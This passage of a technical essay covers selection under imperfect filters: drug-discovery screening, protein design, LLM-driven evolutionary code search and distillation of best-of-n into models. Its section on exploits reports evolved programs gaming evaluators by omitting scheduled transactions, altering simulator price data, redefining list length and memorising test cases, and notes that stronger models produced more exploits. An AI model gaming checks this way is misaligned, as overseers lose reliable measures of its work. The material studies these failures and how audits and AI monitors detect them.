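Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug discovery became less efficient while its tools improved. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and screening later became ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

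Scannell and Bosley's model assumes that a compound's test result and its final outcome, such as regulatory approval, are jointly normal. They call the correlation between the two predictive validity. It is the same r that determined earlier how much of the selection carries over to true value. If 1% of compounds would succeed, the model gives the following shares of successes among those that pass the test.

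| Correlation with outcome | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |

Each step to the right requires testing ten times as many compounds for every one selected. At a correlation of 0.3, testing 100 times as many compounds raises the success rate from 12% to 19%. Raising the correlation to 0.4 instead increases the success rate slightly more, with no extra compounds. Scannell and Bosley conclude that a 0.1 increase in correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number tested, although many people in drug discovery would consider it too small to notice. Extra compounds help more when successes are very rare and the test is already good.

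Adding more mediocre tests is also a weak substitute for a good one. In another of their examples, a tenth of compounds are good and each test alone would pass a tenth of compounds. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, 14 compounds must be screened for each good one found. With three tests in a row, all correlated at 0.6 with the outcome and with one another, the number rises to 70, and a larger share of the compounds that pass are failures.

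To explain the long decline, Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug discovery has used up its best tests. A disease with a good laboratory model tends to get a good treatment, and research then moves on to diseases with worse models. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers also often observed the effects of new drugs directly in patients. They could try only a few compounds this way, but the test was very close to the outcome that mattered.

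This hypothesis is plausible but hard to check. Measuring the correlation properly would require giving people many compounds that had failed in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley admit that estimates will be educated guesses at best, and their results vary somewhat when they replace the normal distribution with other distributions.

The docking results are compatible with this view, even though larger libraries helped. A hit in those experiments is a molecule that binds to its target in a laboratory, and docking scores predict binding reasonably well. Many molecules that bind well still fail in patients because they are toxic or because the target has little to do with the disease, and docking a larger library does not correct a poor choice of target.

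### More candidates, better filters or better generators

The better results in the AmpC screens probably came mostly from having more candidates, since the researchers used the same docking program on larger libraries. They also needed ways to keep artefacts out, because otherwise the extra candidates could have made the results worse. Lyu and colleagues found that molecules identical or nearly identical to natural products, metabolites and existing drugs were 19,000 times rarer in a library of three billion than in the older stock of 3.5 million. The larger libraries still did well, although chemists had long assumed that such resemblance was important for success.

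Protein design allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers have changed the filter and the generator in separate steps. The usual task is to design a new protein that binds to a given target. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett and colleagues (2023) kept an older design method and added a filter that used AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold, two networks that predict protein structures, to check whether each design would fold and bind as intended. Success rates in the laboratory rose nearly tenfold.

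In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson and colleagues (2023) then replaced the generator with a diffusion model, which builds a protein structure by gradually removing noise. They also filtered with AlphaFold2. About 19% of their designs bound to their targets, roughly 100 times the rate of the older method. If the filter accounts for a factor of ten, the new generator and other changes account for about another factor of ten.

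By 2025 laboratories could test a handful of designs instead of thousands. Pacesa and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, reported success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. BindCraft adjusts a protein until one version of AlphaFold2 predicts that it will bind, then checks the result with another version. A design can score well because of errors in the network that guided it, so the second check serves the same purpose as rescoring docked molecules.

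Antibodies are harder to design. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, Chai Discovery (2025) tested up to 20 designs from its Chai-2 model against each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and half of the targets had at least one that did. If every design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 97% of targets would have at least one binder among 20 designs, so targets probably differ widely in difficulty, as math problems do for language models.

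## Evolutionary search: selection repeated over generations

A drug screen usually ends with a few weak hits, which chemists improve by making and testing variants. Evolutionary search works entirely by repeating that last step. Each round starts from the survivors of the previous one, so selection pressure builds up, and flaws in the filter can do more damage than in best-of-n sampling.

### How the loop works

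FunSearch, published in 2024, used a language model to evolve short programs that construct mathematical objects. Its successor, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), evolves whole files of code and has improved on matrix multiplication methods that had stood for over 50 years. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A database of earlier programs supplies a parent and sometimes a few other good programs.
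2. A language model receives the task, these programs and their scores, and writes an edit to the parent.
3. An evaluator runs the edited program (the child) and scores it.
4. The child joins the database, which drops weaker programs when it is full.

The language model is the generator and the evaluator is the filter, but the base distribution now changes every round because the prompt contains programs that survived earlier rounds. Many systems keep several populations, or islands, that occasionally exchange their best programs. This stops one early leader from taking over the whole search (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*).

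In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. They usually evolved programs that search for a construction, giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scoring it by the best construction it found. One slow call to a language model could start a fast conventional search through millions of constructions. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from its language model, whereas FunSearch needed millions.

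*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes the stages of one search. The task was to finish computing jobs by a deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies rent out spare machines at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take them back at any moment. The starting program used these cheap machines until the deadline was at risk. Its early descendants tracked how often cheap machines were available. Later ones switched to reliable machines near the deadline and kept using them until cheap machines had been steadily available for a while. After 100 iterations, which took about five hours and cost less than $30, the best program saved 6% more on average than the best published human-designed policy.

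AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most independent experiments use open systems such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve.

### A solution with 20 parts

Suppose a solution has 20 parts, and the generator gets each part right with probability 1/10. A complete attempt is right with probability (1/10)^20, so independent sampling needs about 10^20 tries.

Now suppose the score counts the correct parts. The search edits one wrong part at a time and keeps an edit only if the score rises. Each part takes 10 tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 200 tries. If the generator has no information about which parts are wrong and picks one of the 20 at random, some edits go to parts that are already right, and the average rises to about 720 tries.

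This saving depends on a score that rises with partial progress. In the next table, the score rises only when a whole group of parts is right, and each try rewrites one unfinished group.

| Parts that must be right together | Average number of tries |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 20 billion |
| 20 | 10^20 |

A convex payoff does not in itself hinder evolutionary search. Selection depends only on how candidates rank, so a payoff that doubles with each correct part guides the search as well as a count of correct parts does. An all-or-nothing payoff gives no guidance until a candidate has every part right, so the developer has to invent a score that rises before the true value does.

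When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching cylinders. In general, they found that AlphaEvolve does well when it can gradually improve a smooth score and sometimes struggles otherwise.

A score for partial progress can also mislead. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible, but the search had stalled because its score gave no credit for coming close. The mathematician was wary of the obvious remedy, rewarding cuts that slice most of the edges, because slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all.

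### Selection pressure compounds

Suppose each round draws n edits of the current program, and the best resulting program becomes the next parent. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a single edit of program x produces program y. Best-of-n sampling makes any outcome at most n times as likely as a single edit would, so y becomes the next parent with probability at most n·p(y|x).

A line of descent x₀ → x₁ → … → x_G therefore has probability at most

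n^G · p(x₁|x₀) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_G|x_{G−1}).

The same cap applies to each program when we add up all the lines of descent that end in it. After G rounds, no program is more than n^G times as likely as it would be after G successive edits without selection. Measured by the logarithm of the cap, G·ln n, selection pressure grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but only logarithmically with the number of draws in a single round.

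| How a search spends 1,000 draws | Highest factor by which a result can become likelier |
| --- | --- |
| 1 round of 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 rounds of 500 | 250,000 |
| 10 rounds of 100 | 10^20 |
| 20 rounds of 50 | 10^34 |
| 100 rounds of 10 | 10^100 |

In the 20-part example, a search that makes one edit for each part in turn gets all 20 right about once in 10^20 runs. If it instead makes 40 edits in each of 20 rounds and keeps the best one each time, it gets all 20 right in 74% of runs, using only 800 draws per run.

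The earlier limit of np on the chance of a harmful result rises to nGp, and p must now be the highest rate of harm per draw for any parent that the search might select. A developer can measure this rate for the starting program but not for parents that don't exist yet. Once a parent has a harmful feature, most of its children will probably have it too.

### Comparing evolution with independent sampling

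Developers often justify evolutionary systems by comparing them with independent draws from the same model. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different uses. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept finding better programs, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its full system with a simpler evolutionary loop and with repeated prompting. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result on packing 32 circles into a square.

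Comparing the methods at an equal number of proposals favours evolution, however, because its prompts contain earlier programs and take more computation to process. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. A proposal in an evolutionary run took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling gets about six times as many attempts.

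They applied this correction to 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). Each run used GPT-5 mini and lasted 200 iterations. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task. They also removed programs that had cheated the evaluator. Evolution then beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations, did slightly worse in one, and won by 23% to 28% in the other three.

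All three large margins came from one task, the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues also repeated parts of the comparison with two other models.

| Task | Evolution's margin, GPT-5 mini | Evolution's margin, other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
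| Packing 26 circles in a square | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Sending data between cloud regions | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling language-model servers | under 1% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

However, the value of repetition depends on the generator as well as the task. Evolution's average margin was 30% with Gemini, compared with 7% with GPT-5 mini.

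As Oved and colleagues acknowledge, the range of budgets compared also favours sampling, because it ends when the 8,000 independent samples run out, after about a fifth of the work in the evolutionary runs. The last doubling of samples added between 0 and 3.6%, depending on the task, while the evolutionary runs were still improving. The margins over sampling are therefore lower bounds on evolution's advantage in longer searches.

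When payoffs are convex, a small percentage gap in score can also mean a large gap in value. On circle packing, a 4% margin is about 0.1 in the sum of the circles' radii, while the best results of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve differ by about 0.0001. If most of the value lies in setting a record, a method that ends 4% short produces almost none of it.

Independent sampling can come much closer to evolutionary search with another generator. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, independent sampling reached 2.632 on circle packing, against 2.636 for ShinkaEvolve. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may account for some of these results.

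They also tested sequential sampling, in which the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random few of those that ran without errors, and then writes another batch. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. It uses the score only to choose the final winner, so the model apparently gains a lot just from seeing earlier attempts. We think this result deserves more attention from people who worry about selection pressure, because this kind of search builds on earlier attempts without selecting for the score in every round.

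Reformulating a problem sometimes helped more than the choice of search method. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the test improved the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

### How much machinery, and how many runs

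Evolutionary systems can have dozens of settings for islands, archives and the choice of parents. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, removed nearly all of these and kept only the best program so far. In the main version, a language model writes 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces the program if its score is at least as high.

Experiments on three problems compared keeping the best program with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program, using the same number of model calls. Keeping the best program was clearly better on circle packing and made no real difference on a problem about sums and differences of sets. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, it produced the best single result, although repeated sampling also did well on average. Each comparison used only three runs per method.

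The circle-packing run set a record among published methods after 14 rounds of 512 edits (7,168 in total), in under five hours. Selecting from 7,168 independent draws can make a result at most 7,168 times likelier, while selecting over 14 rounds of 512 raises that limit to roughly 10^38.

Beck and colleagues then restored the search components one at a time on the minimum-overlap problem. Archives of good programs, deliberately diverse parents, separate populations and feedback from running the code all failed to help. Adjusting the model's weights during the search didn't help either.

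Other tasks may still need an archive. *Let the Barbarians In* describes a search for a faster way to spread a language model's work across processors. The search found a zigzag pattern for assigning the work, but at first the pattern brought no gain and sometimes made the balance worse. Later programs used it at several stages of the calculation, and the final program ran 13 times as fast as a leading AI company's own version. A search that kept only the best program might have lost the pattern before it became useful.

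Developers must also choose between many short runs and a few long ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) tested the same three methods on the same five tasks and found no general rule. With a limit of 800 proposals on the server-scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 iterations. The ranking of methods also changed with the number of runs. On the task of sending data between cloud regions, EvoX was the worst of the three with one run and the best with 40, so comparing single runs would have picked the wrong winner.

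Another choice is how much work to put into each candidate. Ishibashi and colleagues gave their system, Vesper, a fixed budget of 40 million tokens for circle packing. They replaced single model calls with coding agents that read files, run tests and fix their own mistakes before submitting a program. Producing fewer programs with more work on each scored higher than producing many quickly. This result comes from only one task, but it fits the earlier finding that a better generator can help as much as many extra draws. Using agents also makes the generator less limited in scope, since each agent can use its workspace's whole file system.

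### Which tasks reward repetition

Oved and colleagues attribute the large margins on the Heilbronn problem to its long path of improvement, where each good program is a useful starting point for a slightly better one. On their other tasks, GPT-5 mini could write a program nearly as good from scratch for a fraction of the cost. As in the 20-part example, repetition helps most when a single draw rarely gets everything right, a small edit can improve one part without spoiling the rest, and the improvement raises the score.

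Machine learning competitions seem to fit this description. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours on each of ten past Kaggle contests. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such contests, on only two of the ten, while sequential sampling did so on six. But on ten hard optimization problems with a limit of 50 programs each, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a strictly sequential search can commit too early to a poor line of development.

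Small edits also tend to keep a search near its starting point. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, Beck and colleagues' starting code searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known solutions include numbers in the millions. Every method stalled at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. A later run with another model, no starting code and a hint about the size of the numbers reached 99%.

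Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve was good at finding constructions that were within reach of known mathematics but would have taken people a long time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a genuinely new idea. Such an idea may resemble the 20 parts that must all be right together, because having half of it may score no better than having none of it.

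### How an exploit spreads

The highest-scoring program in Oved and colleagues' experiments left out 297 of the 300 database transactions it was supposed to schedule. Its task was to order three batches of 100 transactions so that each batch finished as quickly as possible, but it scheduled only one transaction from each batch. The evaluator checked the schedule for repeats and invalid entries, but not for missing transactions.

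The score was 1,000,000/(1 + T), where T is the total time the schedules take. A complete schedule with T = 227 scored 4,386, and the three-transaction schedule, with T = 46, scored 21,277. Leaving out a transaction raises the score whenever that shortens the schedule, so even partial cheating was rewarded. The best OpenEvolve program omitted only about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973.

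None of the 8,000 independent samples found the full exploit, since the best scored only about 4,200. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found it. A researcher would have found it 5% of the time with one run and about 15% of the time with three. Anyone who kept the best result from all 40 runs would have chosen the exploit.

Once an evolutionary run finds an exploit, selection spreads it to later programs. Suppose one edit in 5,000 produces an exploit, and 95% of an exploit's children inherit it. Among 8,000 independent draws, one or two contain an exploit, and deleting them leaves nearly 8,000 candidates without one. In an evolutionary run that always edits its top program, the exploit becomes the parent as soon as it appears, and about 95% of the later programs contain it.

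This happened in the transaction task. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Removing the winner from such a run only promotes another version of the exploit. The search also kept refining the exploit, so it developed the legitimate programs less than it otherwise would have.

An exploit can cause the search to discard good programs. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the evolved programs were supposed to select which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space was short. Two of them kept everything, because the evaluator did not check how much they returned. In a later run, a program changed code that was meant to be off limits, and the search software did not prevent it. By then the search had discarded a legitimate program from an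 earlier iteration, and the researchers had to go back to it for their final result.

A mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study found that AlphaEvolve had produced a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what the length of a list means. AlphaEvolve could not control the evaluator, but the evaluator relied on the program's output behaving like an ordinary list. Georgiev and colleagues met subtler cases. For example, an evaluator meant to check that a function is positive everywhere may test it only at certain points, so a program can score well with a function that is negative between those points.

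Such exploits are much older than language models. In 2020, Lehman and colleagues published a collection of surprising results from evolutionary computation, many of which had circulated only as anecdotes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add 26 cases from other kinds of machine learning and conclude that modern AI models can make the old problems worse.

Blind selection can spread an exploit, but the language model may also help create one. The prompt in an AlphaEvolve-style search contains the scores of earlier programs and usually asks for a better one. This is a broader aim than in the earlier sorting example, where each call only had to write a working routine. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models produced exploits at higher rates, which would be surprising if exploits were only accidents. Asking for a different working program instead of a higher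 score might reduce this risk, and the success of sequential sampling suggests that this need not make results much worse on some tasks.

### What audits and stricter evaluators achieved

Oved and colleagues audited their runs by rerunning programs and checking whether they had done the whole task. They went through each run in order and tested a program only if it had scored higher than the best valid program so far, which took about six tests per run instead of 200. After the audit, AdaEvolve's best score on transaction scheduling fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times.

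Running a program again does not reveal every exploit. In the task of sending data between cloud regions, one leading program had altered the price data that the simulator used to calculate its bill. Every run gave the same false price, so the researchers caught the exploit only by comparing the altered data with the real network's. On the two mathematical tasks, the evaluators checked the finished construction themselves, and none of the 240 winning programs had used an exploit.

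Auditing programs only at the end of a run cannot recover the search effort that exploits have displaced. Oved and colleagues had to drop three runs from their corrected comparison because all the top programs in those runs were exploits. During the run, Vesper therefore has a second AI agent read the code of each program that passes the evaluator. If the agent judges a program to be an exploit, that program cannot become a parent.

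But the second agent is also an imperfect filter. If it independently catches 90% of exploits, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one gets through, and that one can then become a parent. Bäuerle and colleagues used an AI critic earlier, to look for known weaknesses in an experiment before it started. The critic caught many common problems, but exploits still appeared often. The mathematicians learned to launch a short trial run, find the exploits it produced, fix the evaluator and start again.

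Programs can also exploit the particular examples in a test. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves agent programs that repair security flaws. In one failed search, the reported scores on the 30 tasks used for selection were perfect, up from 46.7 for the original program. In runs of another evolutionary system, some programs had memorized what kind of flaw those tasks contained. One assumed that every flaw was the same memory error in the same branch of text-decoding code. Fresh tasks expose this memorization, so *Harmony Harness* judges security on tasks the search does not optimize for.

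Even without an exploit, the optimizer's curse inflates the winner's score. When Gideoni and colleagues tested evolved procedures for answering competition math questions, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on a new set of questions than on those used for selection. A plain majority vote among several answers dropped by only about five points. Part of the drop came from the new questions being harder, but the winners also scored below their original results on the old questions when the team repeated that evaluation ten times.

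Beck and colleagues made their evaluators stricter after programs began to exploit loopholes in the scoring of the problem about sums and differences of sets. The new version rejects duplicates, wrong data types and numbers large enough to cause arithmetic errors, and it recalculates the score from the solution instead of using the score the program reports.

Beck and colleagues' circle-packing record, 2.6359830849, beats the previous published one by less than one part in 100 million. The usual evaluator lets circles overlap by up to 10^−10, so they allowed no overlap when checking the record. Two competing results posted on the web failed this stricter check. After Beck and colleagues shrank the circles just enough to remove the overlaps, one result fell behind their record and the other stayed ahead by about 10^−15.

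## Training the generator on what the filter selects

In best-of-n sampling, the filter selects the answer the user receives but does not change the weights of the language model that generates the candidates. A developer can instead train the model on the filter's choices, so that it becomes more likely to produce answers the filter would keep.

The main reason to train the generator on what the filter selects is to reduce cost. A company that answers a million questions a day with best-of-100 pays for 100 million draws a day. If training made a single draw as good as the best of 100, the company would pay for one million draws a day, plus the training.

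### How one draw can replace n

The simplest method is to run best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes several answers to a prompt, the filter scores them, and the update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model then writes the next answers.

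Best-of-n distillation has a more exact target, a model whose single draws follow the same distribution as the best of n draws from the original. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, worked out how to train towards it. If p is the original model's distribution and v(y) is an answer's score quantile, best-of-n has the distribution pₙ(y) = n·v(y)^(n−1)·p(y), as derived earlier. Distillation looks for the model π that diverges least from pₙ, and

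KL(π‖pₙ) = KL(π‖p) − (n − 1)·E_π[ln v(y)] − ln n.

Since ln n is a constant, minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing

E_π[ln v(y)] − KL(π‖p)/(n − 1).

Training the generator on what the filter selects is a standard reinforcement learning problem. The reward is the logarithm of the answer's score quantile, and the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength 1/(n − 1), so it weakens as n grows.

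The reward depends only on an answer's rank. An answer at the 1st percentile gets −4.6, the median answer gets −0.69 and the best possible answer gets 0, so most of the reward comes from avoiding bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit than a raw score.

The extreme tail is also hard to learn, because the trainer has to estimate v(y) by comparing an answer with other draws. Sessa and colleagues used 16 draws in one experiment. An answer that beats all 16 gets the same reward whether it is one in 20 or one in a million. Where payoffs are convex, the difference in payoff between those two answers may be larger than the entire payoff of the one-in-20 answer.

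Sessa and colleagues reach further into the tail by repeating the training. Taking the best of n draws from a model that already produces the best of n gives the best of n². Their recommended method repeatedly trains the model to match the best of two draws from a slowly updated copy of itself. If every round worked perfectly, 10 rounds would match best-of-1,024 and 20 rounds would match about best-of-1,000,000. Google used this method to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

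In practice, distillation recovers only part of the benefit. Amini and colleagues trained a small model to write positive movie reviews and compared methods by how much they improved the reviews for a given divergence. Best-of-n did best, and the distilled models came closest to it. Simple fine-tuning on the winners did poorly.

### When best-of-n and reinforcement learning agree

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty maximizes E_π[s(y)] − β·KL(π‖p), where s(y) is the score itself and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(s(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Best-of-n multiplies the original probability by n·v(y)^(n−1), but the two distributions are often close.

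*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that the output distributions of generate-and-filter search and reinforcement learning converge for long texts made of independent tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the proof to texts in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the score adds up along the text. If reinforcement learning may diverge from the original model by δ per token over m tokens, the matching search draws n = e^(mδ) samples. As m grows, the divergence between the two distributions, divided by m, goes to zero, though the total divergence can still grow.

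The formula also shows how much selection training can build into a model. At δ = 0.1, a 100-token text corresponds to best-of-22,000, and a 1,000-token text corresponds to best-of-n with n at about 10^43, which is more samples than anyone could draw.

For outputs of a single token, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the match is exact only if scores have a hard maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. A steeply convex payoff has no such maximum, and the two methods can then differ enormously. In the earlier example, quality is normal with average 5 and standard deviation 1, and the payoff is 2^q. Suppose a trained model behaves like the original 99% of the time and otherwise gives an answer of quality 15 or more.

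| | Average payoff | Divergence from the original | Largest increase in any answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-1,000 | 310 | 5.9 | 1,000 times |
| Trained model | over 360 | 0.48 | about 10^21 times |

The change barely raises the divergence penalty, because the trained model rarely gives the extraordinary answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily small divergence. Real training is much less extreme, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces, and many rewards have a maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer.

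### The stated n is no longer a limit

Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original model, and a perfectly distilled model would keep that cap. Actual training doesn't guarantee this, because it reduces only an average divergence. The model also generalizes to new prompts, where no filter has compared its answers with the original model's.

Selection pressure can also build up unnoticed. Someone who runs best-of-100 on a model trained to match the original's best-of-1,000 output is effectively running best-of-100,000 on the original. A developer who has measured how often the original model produces harmful answers therefore has to measure it again after training, and can't rely on multiplying the old rate by the number of samples.

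### Average quality and the best result

Training usually aims to raise the average score, while a convex payoff depends mostly on the best results. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and training raises the average by 1 but halves the standard deviation. A single draw from the trained model is then better by 1 on average. With about 27 draws, the two models' best candidates are equally good on average. With 1,000 draws, the original model's best candidate is expected to be 3.24 above the original average, compared with 2.62 for the trained model's.

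Beck and colleagues, whose evolutionary search kept only the best program, found a similar conflict when they trained models on the same mathematical problems. They used evolution strategies, adding random noise to a model's weights to make 64 variants, scoring the programs each variant wrote, and moving the weights toward the variants that did well. On circle packing, a positive learning rate raised the average score at the end of the run. But the best single program came from a run with a learning rate of zero, where the variants were random and the model learned nothing.

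Sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model did even better on circle packing and on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly. Adjusting how randomly the model sampled words, to keep its answers varied, did not help either. Many of these comparisons used three runs or fewer. Evolution strategies are also an unusual way to train language models, so the result may not apply to other training methods.

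### Base models catch up with many attempts

There is much more evidence on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version at 128 attempts.

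Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Training can lower coverage. Suppose strategy A solves 60% of problems and strategy B solves only the other 40%. A base model that picks each strategy half the time solves 50% of problems with one attempt and 99.9% with ten. Training that rewards the average success rate of single attempts shifts the model toward A. When the model picks A 90% of the time, it solves 58% of problems with one attempt but only 86% with ten.

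*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves more generally that if every strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any change that raises the average success rate lowers success on at least one problem. This is a strong assumption. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting toward it does no harm.

### Replies, and better measurements

Some researchers replied that the models had not been trained for long enough. ProRL (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, was a prominent attempt to show that longer training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

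Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested the competing claims with a stricter method, which requires clear evidence both that the trained model leads at first and that it later falls behind. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. The length limits also distorted the comparison, because unfinished answers usually counted as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model left 31% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12% for a trained version.

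Failing this test is weak evidence that the base model never overtakes the trained model, because the expected differences are small. Yang estimates that in one comparison, even a simpler test for any deficit had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Yang also ran a comparison with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, to avoid the distortion from length limits, on 1,060 competition problems screened for overlap with training data.

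| Trained model | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead over base model, 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 5.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 3.7 points | −0.1 points |

When allowed many attempts, both smaller models clearly fell behind their base models, including ProRL despite its long training, but neither of the larger models did. The base model's advantage therefore holds only in some cases.

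Yang also traces the losses to problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. These made up 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, although training helped with hard problems on average. For example, ProRL's base model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts at each of two problems. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Even when Yang gave the trained model the first part of a correct solution to a problem it had lost, it usually failed to recover.

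The two-point loss could matter more than the eleven-point gain because it falls on problems that the model has stopped solving altogether. Where payoffs are convex, one of those problems could be worth more than all the easy ones.

### What training can add

Reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that the model almost never solves. If the chance of success is one in 1,000 and the model makes 16 attempts, all 16 fail 98% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so the model has no signal to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this missing signal as the main obstacle to going beyond the base model and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome it.

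Another way is to supply new strategies before reinforcement learning begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) first fine-tuned models to solve puzzles by reasoning forward, backward or both ways. Models trained on only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy on harder puzzles. The model trained on both kept improving because it learned during reinforcement learning which method to use on each puzzle, though it did not invent a new method.

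Training on a stronger model's work can improve both the typical answer and the best one. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, fine-tuned a small NVIDIA model on 1.2 million solution attempts written by DeepSeek's V4 Flash, then used reinforcement learning. They tested it on the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with a maximum score of 600. Its score rose from 130 to 291 with one sample, and from 272 to 461 with the best of 200. The trained model therefore scored higher with one sample than the original did with 200 and perfect selection. Fine-tuning accounted for all but 11 points of the single-sample gain.

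### Training for the best of k

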